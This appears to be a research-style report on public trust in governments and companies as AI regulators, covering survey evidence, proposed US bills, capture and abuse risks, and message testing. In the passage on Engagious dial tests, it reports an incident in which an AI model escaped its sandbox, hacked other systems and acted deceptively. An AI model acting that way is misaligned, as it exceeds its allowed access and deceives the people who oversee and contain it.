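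Ipsos suggests that low trust in the government could explain why Americans are so nervous about AI. Across its 30 countries, however, the correlation between trust and nervousness is only 0.04, or −0.15 without Japan, an outlier. Trust has a much stronger correlation with excitement about AI (0.71). People in trusting countries are therefore more enthusiastic about AI but hardly less nervous. If people in some countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements in general, that could strengthen the correlation with excitement and hide a negative one with nervousness.

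### Three explanations for the differences

One explanation for the differences between countries is the type of regime. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. People in less democratic countries accepted and trusted AI more. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by officials may demand fewer explanations from a machine, and that people who defer to authority or defend existing institutions may accept AI for similar reasons.

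After the researchers controlled for income, education, age, sex and knowledge of AI, countries scoring five points higher on the democracy index had acceptance about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. The link between democracy and trust in AI was no longer significant. The result for acceptance held when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. But the full model has 11 predictors for 47 countries, which makes it hard to separate democracy from wealth or education. Some firmly democratic countries are also exceptions. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which summarises the same survey, lists Norway and Switzerland among the advanced economies with comparatively high trust in AI.

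Another explanation is uncertainty avoidance, meaning how threatened people in a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, tested this using a November 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. In countries with higher uncertainty avoidance, people were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to about AI, or that responsibility for accidents would be unclear. People with either worry were more likely to want public policy to deal with AI.

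That route from culture to regulation is weak. Denmark scores 23 on the index of uncertainty avoidance and Poland 93. The estimates imply that this difference nearly triples the odds of worrying that there is nobody to complain to, which could raise the share of people with that worry from 30% to 55%. People who had it were about 8 points more likely to want government intervention, so the total effect is about

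0.25 × 8 = 2 percentage points

Wilczek and colleagues found no overall link between uncertainty avoidance and wanting government regulation. They controlled for media systems by sorting the ten countries into five pairs, so their results depend on differences within pairs. Ireland and the United Kingdom have identical uncertainty avoidance scores, and about two-thirds of the information comes from comparing Czechs with Poles. The theory does not fit Ipsos's trust figures well either. Uncertainty avoidance is rather low in the United States and rather high in Germany, yet Germans trust their government to regulate AI more than Americans trust theirs.

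Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, examined a 2023 survey of 31 countries and found more positive views of AI where democratic institutions were less developed, possibly because people in those countries prefer an algorithm's precision to inconsistent or corrupt decisions. Howell also considers a rival explanation, that people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies think differently. They rely on institutions rather than friends and family when dealing with strangers, so they may want official assurance before they feel safe with a new technology. If so, AI rules could reassure them even if the rules did little.

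In Ipsos's figures, the countries most excited about AI have the most trusted governments, the opposite of what we would expect if AI appealed mainly to people who are fed up with their officials. But the answers to two other Ipsos questions fit Howell's first idea better. In Argentina, 61% trusted AI not to discriminate, while 38% trusted people not to. In Mexico, the figures were 73% and 53%. There was almost no difference in Singapore (70% and 71%) or Germany (47% and 44%). South Korea fits less well, with a gap of 19 points despite fairly strong institutions. The question about people was also about people in general rather than officials.

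### Why countries can differ from individuals

None of these patterns between countries shows how individuals think. Inferring one from the other is known as the ecological fallacy. An example with invented numbers shows how it can mislead:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government | 80% | 30% |
| Nervous about AI, among people who trust it | 50% | 35% |
| Nervous about AI, among people who do not | 70% | 55% |
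| Nervous about AI, whole population | 54% | 49% |

Within each country, distrustful people are 20 percentage points more likely to be nervous about AI. But nervousness is more common overall in the more trusting country, because something else, perhaps faster automation, makes everyone there more nervous.

Real surveys show a similar mismatch between countries and individuals. Across Ipsos's countries, trust in the government is almost unrelated to nervousness about AI, but among Americans in the AIMS survey it had a correlation of −0.31 with perceived risk. The results for excitement are similar at both levels. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI had more trust in their country to regulate it. In Greece, the difference was 35 points.

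Similarly, even if Howell is right that AI is more popular in countries with corrupt officials, it might not be more popular among citizens who think their officials are corrupt. König found little link between the two views among Germans, though few people in his sample are likely to have experienced much corruption.

### Reading answers given under authoritarian rule

China has the joint highest score on Edelman's trust index, at 80. Some of that trust may be sincere, since people can credit a government with rising incomes or good public services. But people who fear punishment for criticising the state have a reason to overstate their trust in it when surveyed. Censorship can also lead people to sincerely trust a government that they would distrust if they knew about its failures.

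A high score is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many people trust the government. Answers to less sensitive questions are probably more reliable. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents hardly preferred safety rules to pro-innovation rules. This finding is easier to believe than a rating of the government would be, because choosing between two hypothetical AI rules is less risky than criticising the state. Even that choice carries some risk if the state promotes AI as a national goal.

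The problem varies in degree and may also affect Singapore, where the government tolerates less criticism than most Western governments do. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, also found that residents trust their government, universities and military to oversee AI. That makes it less likely that Ipsos's result came from an unrepresentative sample, but respondents could have been equally guarded in both surveys.

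Researchers can estimate the effect of fear with a list experiment. They show a random half of the sample three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half sees the same three plus a fourth, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 60% of people agree with the fourth statement, although hardly anyone has revealed their own answer. If 80% agreed when asked directly, about 20 points of the apparent trust would probably be due to caution. The method needs large samples, and it cannot detect trust that depends on censorship, because people who hold it are answering honestly.

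## Which regulators a distrustful public would accept

A new AI regulator would probably outlast the government that created it, so people deciding whether to accept one have to consider how it would behave under leaders they dislike. They may want AI regulated and still reject every body that could regulate it.

Many Americans would give the government a power that they doubt it can use well. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans said the government should have the authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk (*What do Americans from both parties agree on*, 2026). In Pew's February survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. If the two samples are comparable, at least 57% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans held both views.

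The wording made this power easy to support because it assumed that someone had already found the system to be risky. People who distrust the government may doubt that finding.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked more directly which institutions people would trust. The three researchers, who work at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it is that a "responsible entity" oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or more.

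They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support, and few people seem to have chosen a foreign government or no oversight.

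Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion. That may be right for people who had never thought about the question, but the answer literally means trusting nobody on the list. Undecided people may accept whatever regulator Congress creates, while people who distrust all the candidates may accept none of them. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two groups.

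Managing and operating AI is different from regulating it. Someone can trust an airline to fly planes and still want a government agency to inspect them. The researchers asked about managing and operating AI because they thought people would find this less abstract than a question about governance. The list also left out independent scientific boards, which came first in ITIF's 2026 poll. The ranking is therefore better evidence of who people want to run advanced AI than of who they want to regulate it.

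The researchers also estimated how different groups answered, using a regression that compares each option with "none of the above". For a multinational partnership, the coefficient for the importance of monitoring is 0.208 per point. If one person rates monitoring five points higher than another who is otherwise similar, that multiplies the odds of choosing the partnership by

e^(5 × 0.208) = 2.8

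If people with the lower rating were equally likely to choose the partnership and "none of the above", 2.8 people with the higher rating would choose the partnership for every one who chose "none of the above". The table applies the same calculation to the other coefficients. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Difference between two people | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
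|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates monitoring 5 points more important | 2.8 | (1.1) | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Rates US leadership in AI 5 points more important | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 points more concerned about Chinese leadership | (0.8) | (1.2) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Millennial rather than Generation Z | (1.5) | (0.8) | 7.8 | (0.9) |
| Generation X rather than Generation Z | 1.7 | (1.0) | 4.2 | (0.9) |
| Baby boomer or older rather than Generation Z | 1.8 | (1.4) | 3.8 | (1.0) |
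| Household income of $100,000 or more rather than under $25,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | (1.2) | (0.6) |
| Man rather than woman | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | (1.3) |

Sargent and colleagues emphasise that people who care about monitoring favour multinational partnerships, but these people were also more likely to choose the US government. Private firms were the only one of the four options that they were less likely to choose. Generation Z was much less willing than older generations to choose private firms. Support for the US government did not differ significantly by generation, income or sex.

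The model includes neither party affiliation nor trust in institutions, so it can't show what distrustful people chose. The date matters too, since different people might choose the US government under a Democratic president.

Several bodies can share oversight of AI. Gallup found that majorities favour government regulation, testing by independent experts, shared rules among companies, and cooperation between countries. In a survey of 1,601 Californians, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found support for having government, industry, universities and civil society develop guardrails together, with only a small partisan gap. People who distrust each institution on its own may prefer that the institutions monitor one another.

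### How a forced choice can make an institution look trusted

In the same June survey, Verasight asked about a real dispute. On 12 June, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

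Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, if they had to pick. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

About twice as many people therefore trusted the government more than trusted the company more, but they may not have trusted it much. Suppose that 100 people rate their trust in each from 0 to 10:

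| Number of people | Trust in the government | Trust in the company | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Government |
| 20 | 7 | 4 | Government |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | Company |

If these people were forced to choose, 80% would say they trust the government more, although only 20% rate it above the middle of the scale. Verasight largely avoided this problem by letting people say they had no opinion. Excluding those people from the results would have raised the government's share from 30% to 68%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives a bleaker picture of the institutions, since personal use was the only item on its list that more Americans trusted than distrusted.

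More people were willing to let the government decide than trusted its judgement. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to have the final say, 16% preferred the companies and 35% were unsure. At least 19% of adults would therefore give the government the final say without saying that they trust it more than Anthropic on Fable 5. They may think elected officials have a right to decide even when they decide badly. People in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment also slightly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms.

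Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to trust the government over Anthropic (38% against 9%), but similar shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) thought the government should have the final say. Party seems to matter more for trust in the current administration's judgement than for support for government authority.

### What different regulators would offer

An ordinary government agency would appeal to people who distrust AI companies but not to those who distrust the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. That arrangement does little to reassure people who distrust the president. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that under an earlier draft, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director of the Center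 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI. Doubts about competence are easier to address. Charlie Bullock argues that the federal government has far more money and expertise than the states, and should start hiring now because building technical skill takes years.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would reassure people who think companies hide their problems, because the evaluators would not have to rely on what the companies tell them. But it would also give officials an early look at the most capable systems, which would be unwelcome to people who fear that the government will use AI for surveillance.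 Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see risks as the staff do.

The other two bills rely on private auditors, which they call independent verification organisations. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could block one by withholding approval.

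Auditors reduce the need to trust officials' technical judgement, but companies usually pay the auditors who inspect them. Charlie Bullock thinks an Illinois law with this arrangement will make auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He proposes that a federal agency license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of bad auditors. People would then have to trust the agency, but only to supervise the auditors. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. Auditors accountable for a model's failures would have more reason to look for faults, although nobody could hold them to account after a large enough disaster.

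Independent standards bodies suit people who trust scientists more than officials or companies. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In Quinnipiac's, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards. A standards body can set the tests a model must pass, but somebody else has to stop a model that fails them. Its members may also come from the industry. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that earlier in 2026, the White House wanted industry-led standards and no new federal rulemaking body for AI. To someone who distrusts AI companies, this arrangement is close to self-regulation.

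Courts may appeal to people who distrust regulators, because victims can sue without an agency's permission. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on another House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful whoever is president, but compensation comes after the harm. A lawsuit is of little use if a system does more damage than its maker can pay for, or if nobody can prove which system was responsible.

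An international body would reassure people who distrust their own government or fear a race between countries, but not those who distrust foreign governments. Fathom's *AI Governance* suggests that support for such bodies is fragile. In its survey, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better. Respondents split almost evenly when the question mentioned international coordination, and support fell further when they were told that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. RAND described its "multinational partnership" without that warning, which may partly explain the option's popularity.

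### Capture and abuse

Critics of AI regulators often make one of two objections. The capture objection is that companies will steer whatever body the government creates, because they have the experts it needs, can offer its staff better-paid jobs and can lobby the politicians who fund it. The abuse objection is that a government with the power to block AI models can use it to help its allies and punish its critics.

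In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought that companies' proposals for regulating AI are mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they mainly protect the public, while 15% saw both motives equally. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations demanded that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits and opposed any federal law that would replace stronger state laws with weaker rules.

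Suspicion of regulatory capture is hard to disprove if people treat both a company's opposition to a rule and its support for it as evidence. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews. The company may hope for friendly auditors, or it may want its competitors to face the same checks. The endorsement is a weaker test than whether the rule would make the company do something burdensome that it would otherwise avoid.

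Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was criticized more directly as regulatory capture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The government would first have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics said the bill would let technology firms dictate an acceptable number of deaths.

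The thresholds alone are weak evidence of capture, because the bipartisan July version of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The stronger complaint is about the burden of proof. A regulator that must prove that disaster is imminent may have to allow a model's release because nobody understands the model well enough to prove anything.

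Anthropic's experience supports the objection that governments could abuse their power over AI. The Hill reported that President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after its talks with the Pentagon failed. The Pentagon's supply chain label may be another example, though courts have disagreed about it. The Fable 5 order may have been justified, but Charlie Bullock criticises the government for imposing it without due process.

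He also uses the Fable 5 order as an argument for legislation. The government improvised the ban from powers not designed for AI, so refusing to create a regulator would not have prevented it. A law could set out what evidence the government needs and how a company can respond. But a law can also make blocking routine. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

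### Splitting the power to block

A common answer to both objections is to divide the power between several bodies, but the effect depends on whether one body can block a model alone. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of letting a dangerous model through because companies have captured it, and a 10% chance of blocking a safe model to punish its maker. A second regulator has the same chances, independently of the first. If either can block a model alone, a dangerous one gets through only when companies have captured both (0.2² = 4%), but the chance that a safe one is blocked unfairly rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²). If both must agree to block a model, the chance that a safe one is blocked unfairly falls to 1% (0.1²), but the chance that a dangerous one gets through rises to 36% (1 − 0.8²).

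Suppose also that companies can appeal to a court, which overturns 80% of abusive blocks and, by mistake, 10% of justified ones.

| Who can block a model | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 10% |
| One regulator, with appeal to a court | 28% | 2% |
| Two regulators, either alone | 4% | 19% |
| Two regulators, only together | 36% | 1% |
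| Two regulators, either alone, with appeal to a court | 14% | 4% |

Only the last arrangement does better than a single regulator on both counts. Anthropic's draft is closest to the fourth row, because the Commerce Department and a court would both have to agree before a release could be blocked. Requiring both to agree protects companies from a hostile government but makes dangerous releases more likely. Someone who mainly fears regulatory capture should therefore prefer a regulator that can block a release first and defend its decision in court afterwards.

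The benefit of a second regulator depends on its independence from the first. If the same cabinet secretary appoints the heads of both, a president who wants to punish a company needs to influence only one person. A company may find it just as easy to influence private auditors that it chooses and pays.

Publishing test results helps against both capture and abuse. A captured regulator would have to explain why it approved a model that failed its tests, and an abusive one would have to explain why it blocked a model that passed. But regulators can't publish everything, since a detailed report on how a model helps to make biological weapons would itself be dangerous, so outsiders would have to take some of the most important findings on trust.

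### Whether safeguards raise trust

Support for a safeguard does not show that it would make people trust a regulator more. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted companies to publish safety test results, but Verasight did not ask whether publication would change their opinion of the government. Just Capital did ask about a change in trust. It found that 55% of Americans say they would trust AI models more if development slowed so that companies or others could evaluate each release more carefully. But this measures trust in the models rather than in a regulator, and people are often poor at predicting how their opinions will change.

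In an experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust in government fell when readers learned that citizens might be unable to challenge an AI system's decisions. This is indirect evidence about appeals, but giving AI companies a right of appeal might not increase the public's trust in a regulator, since people who distrust the companies may see it as a loophole.

Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain. If so, published findings and a right of appeal may not win over many people who distrust a regulator from the start. These safeguards may matter most after the regulator's first unpopular decision, when they could limit the loss of trust by giving people more than its word that it had a good reason.

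## Which messages and speakers persuade people with different distrusts

Supporters of an AI regulator have to win over people who distrust different institutions, and a message that persuades one group may put off another. The cultural cognition researcher Dan Kahan explains this with a two-channel model, in which a message carries both information and a signal about whose side it serves. A call for licences can therefore make people who dislike government doubt the warning that comes with it, because believing the warning would feel like siding with their opponents.

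### A test of the two-channel model

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on about 3,000 people, half from a nationally representative American panel and half from an English one. Each person first read one of three randomly assigned news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering, meaning technologies that cool the planet or remove carbon from the air. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had put together from real papers, with evidence that carbon dioxide would do more lasting damage than scientists had thought.

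Participants then rated how sound the evidence was. Hierarchical individualists, who tend to dismiss climate change, rated it 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to worry about climate change, rated it 0.20 lower. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed by 0.37, but more than half of that was because egalitarian communitarians found sound evidence less convincing.

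The working-paper version, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, adds that the groups were about as divided after reading about geoengineering as after reading about traffic lights. Geoengineering avoided the extra division that came with emission limits, but it did not reduce division compared with mentioning no remedy. Kahan and his colleagues reply that outside a laboratory people nearly always hear about a danger along with proposed remedies. They also found that people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the traffic-light group (by 0.13 standard deviations), so a possible technical fix did not make them complacent.

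Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the invented story did not reflect what scientists think. The scientists in the story called geoengineering more effective than even stricter limits, while the published summary describes it only as a supplement to such limits. An honest communicator would have to make a weaker claim, which might have a weaker effect.

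If the model applies to AI, individualists should find a warning about loss of control more believable when the proposed remedy is a prize for engineers who build a reliable off switch than when it is a licensing agency. Egalitarians might find the warning less believable with the prize. A warning with no remedy should divide people about as much as one with the prize. The effects would probably be smaller than for climate change, because Americans with different politics disagree much less about whether AI is dangerous. The experiment sorted people by worldview rather than by which institutions they distrust, and nobody seems to have repeated it with AI.

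### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI on six themes: children, existential risk (such as human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 they recruited 1,063 Americans through five online panels, with demographic quotas. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely to.

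Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the summary of the results it did worst in every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Each respondent saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18), which gave some 3,500 reactions per message, so chance had little effect on how the individual messages ranked. But each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the whole theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

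The method also measures only which messages people prefer, not whether any of them works. Even someone who would be moved to act by all 18 messages has to rank one last. Existential risk may have ranked below jobs because jobs seem more urgent, rather than because people reject the warning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* follows up earlier research in which 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other priorities were more important. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 84% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. People can agree with such statements without giving anything up, so the same people could agree with them and still rank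 existential risk low.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that points the other way. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject. But there was no comparison group, and the respondents had chosen to spend an hour hearing about this danger, whereas most people never go to such a talk.

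None of the six themes was government abuse of AI, and the results do not distinguish people who distrust companies from those who distrust the state. The jobs theme may also be less useful to campaigners than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### A narrative that worked with liberals and conservatives

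Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a way to combine everyday harms with catastrophic ones. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about each line as they hear it. Engagious, a research firm, held two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious does not say how many people took part, how it recruited them or who paid for the tests.

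In the firm's view, one narrative worked with all four groups. It begins with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. After that, it covers future catastrophes, including people using AI to control others and AI threatening humans on its own. It ends with specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

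The July script did not include the incident. Its case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced the warnings with the incident, which most participants had never heard of, talk of catastrophe stopped sounding like fearmongering to them.

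This could equally mean that conservatives distrust the heads of AI companies or that they wanted evidence instead of a prediction. The script also changed in other ways. For example, it now included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and a claim that AI is dehumanising replaced one that AI makes people dumber. To test whether the speaker mattered, Engagious would have needed some groups to hear a company head describe the incident and others to hear someone else describe it. To test the order of the narrative, it would have needed some groups to hear about the catastrophe first.

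The groups also had different doubts about regulation. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and accepted regulation only reluctantly, but they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A list of specific measures may help with both doubts, because people can judge whether a kill switch is a good idea without deciding what they think of government. The list also included tighter export controls on AI chips, which should suit people who distrust China, and freedom for states to pass their own laws, which should suit people who distrust Washington.

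### Rules that could cost the lead over China

Opponents of strict AI rules often warn that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but the margin was smaller than among Democrats. Swartz, the company's head of product, names no outside sponsor and does not say how the company recruited the voters.

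The poll measured voters' policy preferences, not whether the arguments changed their minds. The China argument might have persuaded many voters even if most favoured strict rules after hearing it.

In a similar survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. The China argument may therefore appeal to people who distrust the Chinese government without making them oppose regulation. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement rather than no rules.

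### Experiments on speakers

Few experiments attribute the same warning about AI to different speakers, and no published one seems to compare military officers, clergy, scientists and company heads as sources of warnings about losing control of AI. Most advice about who should deliver such warnings therefore relies on polls about whom people trust, or on research into other topics.

The closest evidence comes from *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that has warned against blocking state AI laws. Respondents rated quotations from five public figures without seeing the names, so the ratings don't measure the effect of the speaker.

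| Hidden speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI serves a rich and powerful elite against working people | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then a White House adviser | The country must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
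| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope's words were the most popular, but this doesn't show whether priests make good messengers, because few people would object to moral discernment, whoever recommended it. Measuring how much each speaker adds or takes away would require showing the names to only some respondents. Naming the Pope might increase support among Catholics, while naming Hawley, a Republican, might lose Democrats who had agreed with his attack on the elite.

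Toscano and Stone randomised the speaker's party. They told respondents that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held a particular position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Harris voters strongly favoured Democrats who would regulate AI companies, and Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who would. Both groups supported candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone advise caution about respondents' predictions of their own votes.

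Support could still fall if one party adopted AI regulation as its own cause. In two experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people supported it less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. Party cues may already be affecting opinions of AI in general. Axios (2026) reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year. It suggests that President Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some of his supporters, but this is a guess without random assignment.

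Speakers also affect how many people hear a message, which experiments miss because they give everyone the same text to read. ControlAI, an AI safety group, sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that received 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A moderately persuasive presenter with a large audience may change more minds than an excellent one whom few people hear.

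### Blaming companies or the government

Messages that blame companies are attractive because only 27% of Americans trusted technology companies to do the right thing in developing AI, according to a survey cited by Climate Power (2026). But such messages will not appeal equally to everyone. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research, 88% of Harris voters said America is rigged for the elite and big corporations, compared with 41% of Trump voters.

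Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) also summarises experiments on more than a thousand videos about many topics. Videos that attacked the winners from AI in populist terms increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the example it gives, the speaker says corporations plan to fire everyone and keep the profits, and promises guaranteed jobs, healthcare and housing. Viewers may have liked the promises rather than the blame. Greater support for Democrats also does not show that viewers wanted AI regulated or feared losing control of it.

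ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises the same script for saying that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. This matters for winning over distrustful people, because an exaggerated claim may persuade people in a test that ends the same day and then damage the speaker's reputation when it proves false.

A deeper worry about blame is that it may spread. A person who hears that AI companies are corrupt may conclude that they have bought the government too, and that no rule will work. The coefficients in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* allow a rough estimate of how much this would matter. Suppose that the ones estimated without perceived risk reflect cause and effect, that trust in AI itself stays the same, and that when trust in one institution falls by a standard deviation, trust in the other either stays the same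 or falls by half as much. For slowing AI, the coefficients were −0.27 for trust in companies and 0.23 for trust in government. If a message that blames companies also lowers trust in government by half as much, the change in support is

0.27 − 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.16

| Effect of the message on trust | Change in support for slowing AI | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers trust in companies only | +0.27 | +0.11 |
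| Lowers trust in companies, and in government by half as much | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Lowers trust in government only | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Lowers trust in government, and in companies by half as much | −0.10 | −0.15 |

Blaming companies would still increase support for slowing AI, but its effect on support for bans would almost disappear. Warning of government abuse would reduce support for both. These estimates come from correlations in 2023 data, not an experiment, so their direction deserves more attention than their size. The measure of trust in government was mostly about enforcement, so the estimate may also be wrong for a story about officials spying on citizens, which could leave trust in enforcement unchanged.

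Randomised tests of messages warning about government abuse of AI are even harder to find than tests of messages blaming companies. A useful test would vary whom the message blames for an incident and measure whether people still believe a rule would work. If blame spreads from one institution to others, that belief should fall even among people who see more danger.

### Whether persuasion lasts

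*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) notes that people's ratings of political content are not necessarily related to how much it changes minds. This is a problem for dial tests and message rankings, which both rely on people's reactions.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with an experiment comparing people who had read a message with people who had not. The researchers recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy through the survey company Cint in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation, AI and jobs from an invented politician, who promised policies to match. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions.

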